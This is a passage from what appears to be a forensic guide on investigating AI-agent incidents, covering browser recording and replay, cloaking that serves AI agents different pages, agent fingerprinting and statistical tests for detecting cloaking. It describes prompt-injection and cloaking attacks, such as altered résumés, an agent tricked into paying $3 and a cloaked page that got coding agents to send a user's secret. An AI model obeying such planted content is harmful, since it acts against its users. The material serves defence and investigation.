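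A .web archive averaged 10.2 MB per site, so an agent that opened 50 pages would produce about 500 MB. That is over a thousand times the 0.4 MB needed to store the text of 50 steps once each. The recorder also has to be running when the agent visits the page, and it works only in Chromium, so it can't capture pages that a fetch tool requests without a browser.

### Replaying a whole visit

Some forensic systems also re-create the visit, including the user's clicks and keystrokes, so that an investigator can stop at any step and examine the page. Neasbitt (2015) presented two early examples. ClickMiner replays recorded network traffic in a browser to work out what the user did, and WebCapsule records inside the browser.

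Allen, Yang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *WebRR* of how such a replay can go wrong. A malicious page contacts its server whenever the browser is idle, and after five seconds requests the attack from the same address. Suppose the browser was idle seven times before the attack arrived, but only five times in the replay. WebCapsule returns the stored responses for an address in their original order, so the request for the attack, now the sixth, gets the empty reply to the sixth idle message. The attack never appears, and the investigator may conclude that there was none.

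Their own system, WebRR, prevents this by dividing the page's script activity into units. A unit may be a script, code that the page scheduled to run later, or the page's reaction to an event such as a click. WebRR records the order of the units and runs them in that order during replay, restoring the page to its recorded state before each one. It also records network responses, the times and random numbers that scripts received, and the values they read from cookies and the browser's storage.

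The researchers tested WebRR with seven attacks on Linux, Windows and Android. Five were phishing, theft of login details, a keylogger, a page that tricked users into clicking hidden elements, and a download that exploited a browser flaw. The other two abused scripts that run in the background. WebRR replayed all seven on all three systems, with every unit in its original order.

They also tried three older systems on four of the attacks:

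| System | Attacks replayed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WebRR | 4 of 4 | Cannot replay some popular sites |
| WebCapsule | 1 of 4 | Does not preserve the order of scripts or restore stored values |
| Mugshot (tested through a similar program) | 4 of 4, after the researchers extended it | A malicious page can disable the recording |
| rr | 4 of 4, on Linux only | Median increase in page load time of 402% |

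WebCapsule's age accounts for some of its failures. It uses a 2014 browser that could not run three of the attacks until the researchers rewrote them in older code. Even then, WebCapsule recorded the attacks but failed to replay them. Mugshot's makers designed it to find bugs, not to investigate attackers. *McFly* (2018) adds that Mugshot's replays can diverge when a page changes its appearance while scripts are running, as with some animations.

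WebRR increased page load times by an average of 3.44% and needed about 17 MB of storage per minute of active browsing. For one employee, that is roughly 2.2 TB of data in a working year, much of it personal. Allen and colleagues suggest encrypting the logs for different sites and periods with different keys, and having a separate party hold the keys, so that an investigator can open only the relevant part.

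These results are stronger evidence that the method works than that it works across the web. Several of the attacks ran on pages the researchers had set up, and when they examined ten popular sites that had caused trouble, they found that WebRR could not yet handle features used by Google, Amazon, Reddit and YouTube, among others. They designed WebRR for employees' browsing and did not test it with AI agents, although the same kind of recording could in principle work for an agent that browses through Chromium.

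### A page that existed once

The hardest page to reconstruct is one that a script assembles for a single logged-in user. Suppose the agent had paid its $3 on an honest software company's customer portal (this version of the incident is also constructed):

1. At 14:02 the server sends the same HTML that every customer gets, with an empty space and a script.
2. The script requests the account's details. The server replies that the account is on a free trial that ends at 15:00.
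3. The script looks in the browser's storage and finds that this user has already dismissed two reminders.
4. It subtracts the current time from 15:00 and writes into the empty space: "Your trial ends in 58 minutes. Pay $3 to keep your licence."

The agent pays, and the server changes the account from "trial" to "paid". A minute later, the same user in the same browser gets a thank-you message. No later request to the portal can retrieve the demand, because the payment removed it. No server sent the sentence containing "58 minutes" either, so a search of the saved responses for that phrase will find nothing.

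What an investigator can still establish depends on what the company recorded at the time:

| Record from Tuesday | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| HTML and script | The portal could produce such a demand |
| HAR or WARC file | The trial ended at 15:00, but not whether the script showed the demand |
| .web archive | The script wrote the sentence into the page |
| WebRR recording | The same, and how the page looked at that step, if WebRR supports the features the portal uses |
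| Model input | The sentence reached the model |

Replaying the HAR file on Wednesday would not reproduce the page, because the clock would be past 15:00 and the browser's storage would contain no record of the two reminders. The investigator can set the clock back to 14:02, but the reminder count is not in the file unless the script also sent it over the network. If the script shows the demand only after two reminders, the replayed page will stay blank.

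The WebRR tests included a very similar case, in which the attack that stole login details first checked the browser's storage to see whether the user was a target. WebCapsule did not restore the stored value, so its replay did not identify the user as a target and showed no attack. WebRR restored the value, and its replay showed the attack.

A HAR file from a logged-in session may contain the cookie that identifies the user, and anyone who steals that cookie could use it to enter the account. The investigator can remove the cookie before sharing the file and lose little information, because the server's response contains the account details.

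Even a perfect recording of the browser does not show what text the model received. The investigator also has to establish when the agent's tool extracted the text and what the page contained at that moment. The countdown changes every minute, so the tool would have extracted "57 minutes" at 14:03. If the tool extracted the text before the account details loaded and did not read the page again, the model received a blank where the details should have been, and the demand cannot explain the payment.

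## Cloaking: sites that answer AI systems differently

Ordinary variation could explain why the developer found a harmless page on Wednesday. The site may also have recognised the agent on Tuesday and given it a page meant only for AI systems. This would be *cloaking*, which means serving materially different content at the same address depending on who appears to be asking, to mislead one of the audiences. A difference is material if it could change what a reader believes or does, so a new date in the footer doesn't count.

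Saved responses can prove that a server sent a demand for $3 to requests that named an AI agent but not to ordinary browsers. An investigator can only infer whether the site's owner meant to mislead, based on what the two pages contain and how the server chose between them. A finding should state the difference in responses separately from the owner's intent, because the difference remains proven even if the inference about intent turns out to be wrong.

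Cloaking also differs from hiding text on a page. The real licence-key page placed its instructions off-screen, in HTML that people's browsers also received. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* points out that a suitable scan can find such text, but scanning what people receive cannot reveal a version that the server sends only to agents.

Cloaking began with spammers who gave search engine crawlers a page written to rank well and gave people a different one. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour (2012), in *A SURVEY ON WEB SPAM DETECTION METHODS*, define syntactic cloaking as sending different content to crawlers and browsers. Semantic cloaking is the subset of these cases in which the difference is meant to deceive the search engine's ranking. A news site that changes its front page between a crawler's visit and a person's would look like syntactic cloaking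 to anyone who compared one copy of each. Semantic cloaking is closer to the definition used here because it requires an intent to mislead.

### Hard cases

Serving AI systems a plain-text version of a page is not cloaking if the content is the same. Search Engine Journal's *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We’re Building For AI* accepts this practice and objects only when a site gives different audiences different information. An investigator still has to compare the wording of the two versions, since the conversion to plain text could accidentally drop a warning.

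Redirects can give AI systems different information for honest reasons. In April 2026 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced redirects that affect only crawlers collecting training data. The company had found that these crawlers read outdated documentation for its software as often as the current version, despite warning banners. According to Cloudflare's *Redirects for AI Training enforces canonical content* (2026), the feature relies on the canonical tag, a line of HTML that names the authoritative version of a page. When a verified training crawler requests an old page, Cloudflare redirects it to the address in the tag. Human visitors and users' AI agents still get the old page.

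The server gives visitors materially different text depending on who they are, but this isn't cloaking, because the purpose is to correct the crawler's information and the redirect openly gives the new address. It can still confuse an investigation, since a log entry showing that OpenAI's training crawler reached the new documentation doesn't show that ChatGPT's fetch tool did.

A newspaper with a paywall might let a search engine's crawler read a whole article but show other visitors one paragraph and a price. Those visitors know that something is missing, so the newspaper has not misled them. It would be misleading if the crawler's copy contained claims that no subscriber ever sees.

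A site that returns a block page is openly refusing access. Such refusals are common. In one period charted by Cloudflare, 8.3% of AI crawlers' requests received status code 403 (forbidden). According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network's default settings for new domains now also block suspected agents from any page with advertisements.

Some sites deceive bots instead of blocking them. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends suspected bots to AI-generated decoy pages designed to waste their time and computing power. If a bot mistakes the decoy for the real site, this meets the definition of cloaking, even though the site owner is acting in self-defense and doesn't want to harm the bot's users. Whether a site intended to mislead a bot is therefore a separate finding from whether it intended an attack.

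Labelled advertising that only AI systems receive is harder to classify. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, found that Time magazine serves some AI crawlers advertisements that its human readers don't get. If the material is labelled as sponsored, the publisher has disclosed that to the model. But a chatbot may repeat the advertiser's claims without the label, and its user would then mistake an advertisement for an ordinary answer. Comparing the two versions of the page can't establish whether the publisher intended that, so an investigator can record the difference and the label and leave the intent open.

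### How a site recognises an AI system

A site that cloaks has to sort its visitors, and it can start with the first request. The user-agent string may name an AI product. The network address shows whether the request came from a data centre or a home connection. The TLS fingerprint comes from an unencrypted message that the visitor's software sends at the start of an encrypted connection, listing the encryption methods and options it supports. The contents and order of the list depend on the software, so the site can detect a program that identifies itself as Chrome but connects like a simple download tool.

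If the visitor runs scripts, the site can also read browser properties such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores, and track how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. Cookies may reveal earlier visits.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) measured how much some of these signals reveal about a visitor. They sent six AI agents, several conventional automation tools and human testers to their own websites, then trained a program to identify the type of visitor.

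| Signals used | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| TLS fingerprint | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Network address and TLS fingerprint | 81% |
| Browser properties | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

Agents that run in the cloud were easier to recognise than agents on a user's computer. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI runs on its own systems, had a TLS fingerprint that no other tool in the study shared, and always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. Claude for Chrome, an extension in the user's browser, used the same connection as a person at that computer and often had the same TLS fingerprint. The "stealth" modes meant to make some tools look human often made them easier to spot, because the altered details contradicted one another. The human visits all came from two Linux computers, so the 99% figure may not hold for the wider public.

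Simple fetch tools are even easier to detect. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of the experiment because the plain requests these assistants send typically make them trivial to identify. If the coding agent in the constructed incident used such a tool, the site could have chosen a special page for it before sending any content.

### Seven agents and 56 students

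Agents that use a real browser are harder to recognise from technical details alone. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (*FP-Agent*, 2026) built a test website and had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits. The researchers trained classifiers on browser properties, on behaviour and on both. They scored them with F1, which combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

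The classifier scored 0.82 on browser properties and 0.999 on behaviour. Three of the agents produced identical browser properties when they ran on the same Mac, so the classifier could not reliably separate them by those properties. Their behaviour differed much more. Some agents typed with only a few milliseconds between keys, and others pasted whole passages. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac and then pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut. Every agent's pointer jumped straight to the place it clicked instead of moving across the page as a person's does.

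The near-perfect score applies to tasks the classifier was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone. Adding browser properties raised this to between 0.93 and 0.97. The classifier was trained on only these seven agents, so it couldn't have identified an eighth.

The researchers tested Cloudflare's free bot detection on the same seven agents, with its controls for AI bots switched on. It fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks. A site owner with better tools than this free service could recognise more agents. The result suggests that an agent can pass a common commercial check and still be recognisable to a site that runs closer checks.

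However, identifying visitors by their behaviour takes time. With both kinds of signal, the classifier's score levelled off after about a minute. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified visitors with 100% accuracy from complete visits, but their F1 score after three requests was only a little over 60%. A site that sorts visitors by behaviour must therefore send something before it knows who is visiting, then change that page or a later one. So the first page of a visit may be harmless even if the third was not.

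### Which signals an investigator can reproduce

To get the agent's version of a page after an incident, an investigator has to match whatever characteristics of the agent the site checks, some of which are easy to copy.

| Signal | When the site can use it | Can an investigator reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | First request | Yes, by copying it from the operator's log |
| Network address | First request | Only by using the same service or connection, and the address may have changed |
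| TLS fingerprint | First request | Yes, with the same software version or a program that imitates it |
| Browser properties | Once scripts run | Mostly, with the same browser on a similar machine |
| Behaviour | During the visit | Roughly, by giving the same agent the same task |
| Earlier visits | First request | Only in part, from saved cookies |

A few agents also sign their requests. ChatGPT Agent adds a cryptographic signature so that sites can verify it, and nobody without OpenAI's key should be able to produce one. A dishonest site could use the signature to confirm that a visitor is a real agent. The investigator would then have to run ChatGPT Agent itself, because copying its user-agent string would not be enough.

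Earlier visits are the hardest to reproduce. According to Fayolle and colleagues, Claude for Chrome can inherit cookies from the user's browser, and OpenClaw keeps cookies between sessions, while Browser Use starts each session without them by default. An investigator who has the cookies can send them again, but the site may also keep its own record of visitors, which outsiders can't reset. If it shows the $3 demand only once to each network address, every later request from the company's office will get the harmless page, even with the right agent, software and cookies.

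### Tests of cloaking against AI systems

SPLX, a company that sells AI security services, describes two of its own demonstrations in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). In both, the site used only the visitor's user-agent string to decide which version of a page to serve. In one, SPLX invented a job and five candidates and put each résumé on its own web page. Four of the pages were the same for every visitor, but the fifth, for "Natalie Carter", gave AI systems a version with grander job titles and added claims of leadership.

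SPLX asked Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, to score the candidates based on the web pages. It then gave the same model downloaded files of the résumés that people saw.

| Candidate | Score from the web pages | Score from the files |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie Carter | 88 | 26 |
| Jessica Morales | 78 | 78 |
| Brian Lee | 38 | 38 |
| Marcus Nguyen | 34 | 34 |
| Danielle Price | 27 | 27 |

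The altered résumé moved Carter from last place to first. The switch from web pages to files could also have affected the scores, but the other four scores did not change, so the text is the likely cause. This was a small test on the vendor's own pages, and SPLX reports one score per candidate in each condition. The test shows that cloaking can change a decision but does not measure how often it would.

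Neither the altered résumé nor SPLX's other demonstration, a website for an invented designer, contained instructions to the model. People who visited the website saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI systems received a page calling the designer a "Notorious Product Saboteur", and Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations. An investigator who searches an agent's input only for commands would miss the false content in both cases, but comparing the version served to AI systems with the version served to people would reveal it.

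*A Whole New World* considers a hypothetical attacker who controls a website and uses cloaking to deliver instructions to visiting AI agents. The attacker wants the agents to act against their users without anyone noticing. The site examines each visitor and serves the harmful version only when the signs of an AI agent are strong. People, known security crawlers and visitors the site cannot identify get the harmless version. Once the agent has complied, the site can give it the information the user wanted, so the finished task looks normal.

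The paper describes a test of this on an internal website made to look like documentation for programmers. The version for agents asked for a secret value stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded against the coding tool Cursor with each of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The experiment used one site and one coding tool, and the paper doesn't report the number of attempts, so the result shows only that such an attack is possible.

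The attacker's site serves the harmless page to any visitor it can't clearly identify as the agent, so an investigator who imitates the agent imperfectly will get the same page as the developer's browser.

### Cloaking outside tests

Confirmed cases of malicious sites that cloak against AI agents are hard to find. Most of the malicious pages that researchers have described in detail hide their instructions in content that anyone can download. For example, Unit 42 found a scam advertisement containing 24 attempts at prompt injection, which used methods such as invisible text, encoded text and scripts. The researchers could read all of them in the page's code.

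One apparent report of real attacks is a retelling of the SPLX test. The security company Aviatrix writes that "threat actors" set up malicious websites to mislead AI crawlers in October 2025, but the details match SPLX's demonstration. Before citing an earlier case, an investigator should trace it back to whoever saw the pages.

Criminals already use cloaking. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes a site that offered people a fake ChatGPT app but showed the harmless-looking page of an augmented-reality company to URLScan, a service that inspects suspicious pages. A site that can tell automated visitors from people would need few changes to show the dangerous version to the automated visitors instead.

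The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because the usual searches would miss them. Google's count of planted instructions came from Common Crawl, a public archive. A cloaking site would probably show the archive's crawler its harmless version, unless it treated that crawler as an AI system. Google lists several limits of its search, such as the absence of most social media, but does not mention cloaking. Academic research has a similar gap. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reviews studies of how sites treat AI visitors and finds that they measure the sites' declared rules, whether crawlers obey those rules, or whether agents can be detected, but not what content an agent received.

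An invented example shows how little a clean archive copy proves. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a site cloaks against agents, and that a cloaking site would show the archive's crawler a harmless page 95% of the time. A site that does not cloak, and has nothing to hide, always shows it a harmless page. After finding a harmless copy, the investigator should put the chance of cloaking at

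(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 9.5%.

The copy has lowered the estimate by half a percentage point.

Some evidence suggests that malicious cloaking is still uncommon. Most of the planted instructions that Google found were crude, and off-screen text was enough to get some of Zscaler's test models to make payments, so attackers may not yet need anything more elaborate. Cloaking by user-agent string is also easy to detect, since anyone can request the same page with two different strings. If popular sites were doing it maliciously on a large scale, someone would probably have noticed. This reasoning is much weaker for a little-known site that checks network addresses or signatures, or that shows each visitor the harmful page only once.

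## Fetching the page again and comparing

The quickest test for cloaking, which takes about a minute, is to request the page once with the agent's user-agent string and once with an ordinary browser, then compare the two copies. But two copies of a page that isn't cloaked often differ too. Wu and Davison's *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* gives the example of a college home page that features a different member of staff on every visit. An investigator with only one copy of each kind could easily mistake this for cloaking.

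Fetching several copies of each kind helps with this:

1. Request the page several times as the agent would.
2. Request it equally often with a browser, mixing the two kinds of request so that neither group is older than the other.
3. Compare the copies within each group, to see how much the page varies for one kind of visitor.
4. Compare copies from different groups. If they differ much more than copies within a group do, the server is probably choosing its answer by the type of visitor.

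At the college, two browser copies would differ from each other as much as a browser copy differs from an agent copy, so that difference would no longer be a reason for suspicion.

### From four copies to 33

Researchers developed this method to catch spammers who deceived search engines. In a 2005 workshop paper, Wu and Davison compared more than two copies of each page. They found that about 9% of 47,170 pages from popular searches gave crawlers and browsers different content. Many of the differences were harmless, such as advertising links that only browsers received.

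"Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web" (2006) describes an automatic way to find pages that deceive search engines by sending crawlers content that differs from what browsers receive. The method fetches each page once as a crawler and once as a browser, and keeps the page only if the crawler's copy has more than three words that the browser's copy lacks. It fetches the remaining pages once more each way. A classifier then uses 162 features of the four copies, such as how many words appear in one copy but not another, to identify the deceptive pages. In tests, 93% of the pages it flagged were deceptive, and it found 85% of the deceptive pages.

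They also tested how the extra copies affected accuracy, using 400 pages from a large web directory. The share of the classifier's flags that were correct rose from 77% with two copies of each page to 91.5% with four, but the share of deceptive pages it found fell from 90% to 82.7%. All the requests came from a university's network, so the method missed sites that choose what to show visitors based on their network address.

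Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011), in *Cloak and Dagger*, fetched each page while posing as a visitor who had clicked on a search result, as Google's crawler, and as a visitor who had come directly. The direct visit helped with sites that show a scam only to people arriving from a search engine. Their system, Dagger, discarded pages whose copies were nearly identical. It then compared the search visitor's copy with the excerpt in the search results, which came from what the real crawler had received. Finally, it compared the arrangement of HTML tags, because a page's structure changes less often than its words.

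When the researchers manually checked the pages Dagger had flagged, 29 of 317 from Google's results (9.1%) and 9 of 75 from Yahoo's (12%) were harmless. All of these sites did send people and crawlers different content, but for harmless purposes.

In 2016 Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, in *Cloak of Visibility*, began with the spammers' tools. They bought ten cloaking programs, at prices from $167 to $13,188, and took them apart to see what they checked. Then they built a crawler with 11 profiles, which combined different browsers, networks and habits, and fetched each page three times with each profile. For every page they calculated

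(difference between profiles) / (difference between repeated fetches with one profile).

A high ratio means that the page differs more between visitors than between repeated fetches by the same visitor. The researchers measured differences in features including text, page structure, screenshots and network requests, and gave the measurements to a classifier. On 94,946 labelled pages, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of the legitimate ones and missed 18% of the cloaked ones.

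Some of the errors could easily recur in an investigation of an AI agent. The researchers set no time limit for the 33 visits, so some legitimate pages changed before the visits were finished. Cloudflare's "checking your browser" screen replaced the page in some copies and looked like part of a scam. Some cloaked shops were so unreliable that repeated fetches with one profile differed as much as fetches with different profiles, which hid the cloaking.

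A false-alarm rate of 0.9% can also produce many wrong flags if the investigator tests many pages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pages cloak. The classifier would flag 82 of them, along with about 89 of the 9,900 pages that don't, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A flag is stronger evidence when the investigator already had a reason to suspect the page, as with the licence-key site.

Duan, Wang and Lee (2017), in *Cloaker Catcher*, moved the comparison into the user's browser. A server collects several crawler copies of a page and sorts them into groups of similar copies. The browser then checks whether the user's copy is an outlier. To make this fast, the system reduces each copy to short fingerprints that stay similar when the pages are similar. It flags the user's copy if, for every group,

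*d* − *R* > *μ* + *Tσ*

where *d* is the distance from the user's copy to the centre of the group, *μ* and *σ* are the average and spread of the distances within the group, *T* is a threshold, and *R* is an allowance for steady, harmless differences such as advertisements.

With six crawler copies per page, the system caught 97.1% of cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. The researchers had already removed pages whose copies matched, so the false-alarm rate across all pages would be lower. But the crawler copies in the test did not come from Google's network, and the user copies did not come from real users. The 97.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well the system detects sites that sort visitors by network address, which it was meant to catch.

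| Study | Copies per page | False alarms | Cloaked pages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Davison, 2006 | 4 | 7% of flags | 15% |
| Dagger, 2011 | 3 | 9% to 12% of flags | Not measured |
| Invernizzi and colleagues, 2016 | 33 | 0.9% of honest pages | 18% |
| Cloaker Catcher, 2017 | 7 | 0.3% of honest pages that vary | 2.9% |

The outlier test suits an operator who saved Tuesday's response but doesn't know whether people would have received the same page. The investigator uses the saved response in place of the user's copy and compares it with several copies collected with a browser. Nobody has to imitate the agent, because the operator already has the agent's copy.

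### Why AI agents are a harder case

The spammers in these studies had to show the scam to ordinary people, and a researcher can imitate an ordinary person fairly easily. Wang and colleagues relied on this. They requested a sample of 20,000 cloaked pages again through Google Translate, whose requests come from Google's network, and found that more than half of the pages checked whether a visitor really came from Google. Dagger still detected them all, because its imitation browser had received the scam. (The sample consisted of pages already known to cloak, so the experiment could not show how many others Dagger had missed.)

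When a site targets AI agents, the investigator has to imitate an agent instead. If the imitation is poor, both groups of copies will be harmless and the investigator will find nothing by comparing them. The error rates in the table therefore don't apply to AI agents.

Most later research on AI systems has not measured whether a page's text differs between visitors. Kang and colleagues showed that a site can tell six agent frameworks from people and from older crawlers. Sakib and colleagues measured blocking and tracking across 2,000 websites for different crawler set-ups, including agents, but did not compare the text. SPLX compared the text, but on pages it had written itself.

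### A worked example with eight fetches

A simple way to compare two copies is to list every run of three consecutive words in each and calculate the Jaccard index, which is the number of runs that appear in both copies divided by the number that appear in either. Demir and colleagues used this index to compare page elements.

"A licence key costs $3" contains three runs of three words: "A licence key", "licence key costs" and "key costs $3". "A licence key costs nothing" also contains three, two of which are the same. The sentences share two of four distinct runs, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The investigator should reduce both copies to plain words before comparing them, or the differences between HTML and Markdown will outweigh any differences in the text.

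Suppose the investigator fetches the licence-key page four times as the agent and four times as a browser. The numbers in this example are invented. All eight copies share 200 runs of documentation. Each copy also has 10 unique runs from a "tip of the day" that changes on every load. Another 40 runs, which contain a demand for $3, appear in all four agent copies but in none of the browser copies.

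| Pair | Shared runs | All runs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two browser copies | 200 | 220 | 0.91 |
| Two agent copies | 240 | 260 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 200 | 260 | 0.77 |

The average similarity is 0.916 within the groups and 0.769 between them. The score for this page is the difference, 0.147.

To judge whether chance could produce such a score, the investigator can mix up the labels. There are 70 ways to split eight copies into two groups of four, and each split has a score:

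| Split | Number of ways | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All agent copies in one group | 2 | 0.147 |
| Three agent copies and one browser copy in one group, the reverse in the other | 32 | 0.018 |
| Two of each kind in both groups | 36 | −0.024 |

If the type of visitor made no difference, the true split would be no more likely than any other to have the highest score. The p-value is the share of splits that score at least as high as the true one. Swapping the labels "agent" and "browser" leaves the score unchanged, so the true split always ties with at least one other. The p-value here is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is the smallest possible.

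With two copies of each kind there are only six splits, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/6, and this test cannot settle the matter for a single page. With five copies of each kind there are 252 splits, and the p-value can be as low as 2/252, or about 0.008. Wu and Davison instead used a classifier that had learned from many other pages.

The calculation assumes that the investigator put the eight requests in random order. If all the agent requests went out before the browser requests and the owner edited the page in between, the score would be just as high. Alternating agent and browser requests protects against a single edit, but a server that switches between two versions on every request would then give every agent request one version and every browser request the other.

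A p-value of 0.03 is also weak evidence when the investigator tests many pages. If the agent opened 35 pages before it paid, about one of them could produce this result by chance. The probability that the site was not cloaking also depends on how likely cloaking was before the test, so the p-value alone does not give that probability.

The score measures how much text differs, not how important the difference is. A page of 202 words has 200 three-word runs. Changing "optional" to "required" in the middle of it alters three of them, so the similarity is 197/203, or 0.97. Dagger treated copies that differed by 10% or less as nearly identical and would have discarded this page. The test with shuffled labels could still detect the change if the rest of the page stayed the same between fetches. Either way, the investigator should list and read the phrases that appear in every agent copy and in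 no browser copy.

### The Time magazine case

Time magazine is a public example of a site that responds differently to AI systems, and it shows how fetching a page again can go wrong. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the publisher began making Markdown versions of its pages in June 2026. By the end of July it was putting ads in them, and Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers.

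The trade press did not explain how the system worked. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, found out by requesting Time's articles under different names. The address of an article stayed the same, and the server chose the version according to the visitor:

| Name in the request | Response |
|---|---|
| Chrome | HTML, 264 KB for one article |
| Google's and Bing's search crawlers | The same HTML |
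| Crawlers and fetch tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity | Markdown, with an advertisement on about a quarter of pages |
| Common Crawl's and Meta's crawlers | Status code 406 (not acceptable) and an empty body |

On pages that had an advertisement, it came between the headline and the article and made up 41% to 70% of the page. Ally's advertisement contained tables of facts about the bank and seven questions with answers, including one about which online banks charge no fees at cash machines. A label at the top identified it as sponsored content. Lane objects that many AI systems split a page into passages, so a passage from the middle of the advertisement would reach the model without the label, as Time's own text.

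Lane calls this cloaking. The difference in content is clear, but Time's intent remains open.

The table shows Lane's corrected results. The first tests used only the download program curl. Requests that named GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or Claude-User got a 406 error, so Lane concluded that Time was blocking OpenAI's training crawler and the tools that fetch a page for a user. This also made business sense, because Time could have been refusing those visitors and selling advertisements only to the companies' search crawlers.

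Then Lane sent the same user-agent strings from a Python program, and all three requests returned the Markdown, including the advertisements. Changing curl's HTTP version and its headers for formats and compression did not explain the difference, so Lane inferred by elimination that the server was responding to the TLS fingerprint. The server apparently refused requests that had an AI company's bot as the user agent but curl's TLS fingerprint. It did return the page when curl sent Chrome's user-agent string.

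This inference by elimination is reasonable, but the two programs may differ in ways Lane didn't test, such as the order of their headers. A direct test would keep curl and change only its TLS fingerprint.

The Python result shows only what a Python program receives when it identifies itself as GPTBot. The real GPTBot, connecting from OpenAI's network, could receive something different, though other reports make it likely that the two match. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*, which quotes Schmalbach, also describes a separate version of the site for crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity.

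Suppose ChatGPT had recommended Ally Bank, and an investigator wanted to know why. If the investigator had used only curl, they would have concluded that ChatGPT could not read Time's articles and ruled out Time as a source.

Each advertisement carried an identifier that changed on every request, so four fetches of one article gave four different files with the same advertisement in them. A hash of the whole page would therefore never match from one fetch to the next. But if an operator's log contains one of these identifiers, the advertising company may be able to connect it with a single request.

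Lane also read Time's llms.txt, a file where a site can state its rules for AI systems. It allowed OpenAI, Perplexity and two other companies and excluded everyone else. Requests sent under the names of Anthropic's tools still got the Markdown and the advertisements, so a site's published policy is poor evidence of what its server sent.

### From Wednesday's page to Tuesday's input

Suppose the investigator's re-fetches on Wednesday succeed. All four agent copies contain the $3 demand and none of the browser copies do. The step from there to the agent's input on Tuesday needs four premises:

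1. The agent's fetch tool requested the page live on Tuesday.
2. Neither the site's rule for sorting visitors nor the page it gives to agents has changed since then.
3. The site puts the investigator's requests in the same class as the agent's.
4. The difference between the two groups of copies exceeds ordinary variation.
5. Therefore the site sent the agent the $3 demand on Tuesday.

Even then, the investigator has to check that the demand survived extraction and any length limit before it reached the model.

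Instead of fetching the page live, the tool may have used a stored copy from before the site began cloaking or was broken into. A retrieval time in the tool's saved response would settle this. So would a matching entry in the site's access log, if there is other evidence that the tool used that response. If the tool used a stored copy, the argument can still work, but its other premises must hold for the time the copy was retrieved.

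Sites can quickly change how they respond to AI bots. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that Time decided in May 2026 to block all AI bots except those on an approved list. The Markdown pages followed in June and the advertisements by the end of July. An AI system could have received three different responses from the same address in one summer, and a fraudster with one small site can change its responses in minutes.

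The best evidence is a dated record of the site's settings, from a cooperative owner or hosting company, or a copy of the page that somebody else made on Tuesday. Without either, finding the demand on the page on Wednesday is fairly good evidence that it was there on Tuesday, because a fraudster who has just been paid has a reason to remove the demand and little reason to add one. Its absence on Wednesday is much weaker evidence that it was absent on Tuesday.

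The premise about classes fails if the investigator imitates the wrong program. An agent that runs on Claude does not necessarily visit sites under the name ClaudeBot. Claude for Chrome works inside the user's own browser, and OpenClaw also browsed through the user's Chrome in the experiments by Fayolle and colleagues. A site that serves the demand only to visitors named ClaudeBot would have sent these agents the harmless page, but it would send the demand to an investigator using that name. The investigator could find the name the agent used in the operator's log of request headers. The most convincing test is to run the same version of the same agent from the same place.

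Ordinary variation is the easiest objection to answer, because the investigator can make more requests in random order. The content of the pages can also help rule it out. For example, a site might test two prices on its visitors, but an honest test would not show the higher price to every AI agent and to none of the browsers.

If the investigator were, for illustration, 90% sure of each of the four premises, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The conclusion would be at least that likely, because it can be true even if a premise is false. For example, a stored copy from Monday may have contained the same demand.

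### When the copies match

If all eight copies are the same, the site served the same page to these requests, from these addresses, at these times. This is not enough for the investigator to report that the site does not cloak.

The site may have detected that the request came from an investigator. One of the cloaking programs that Invernizzi and colleagues bought came with a list of more than 51 million network addresses belonging to security companies, universities, hosting firms and others. A request from any of these addresses would get the harmless page, even if it imitated the target well in every other way.

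The site may also have responded differently because the investigator had visited before. Two of the ten programs could hide the scam from anyone who had visited in the past 24 hours. With such a site, only the first request from each address is informative, so eight requests from one office provide little more information than one.

The site may also show the harmful page only some of the time. If one agent visit in ten gets the harmful page, the probability that four agent requests all miss it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Getting that below 5% would take 29 requests, each from a new address if the site also tracks visitors.

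A matching copy in an archive doesn't settle the question either, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge about their search of Common Crawl. Time's server refused all requests that used the name of Common Crawl's crawler, so a search of that archive would probably not find the Markdown pages.

### Asking from the provider's own network

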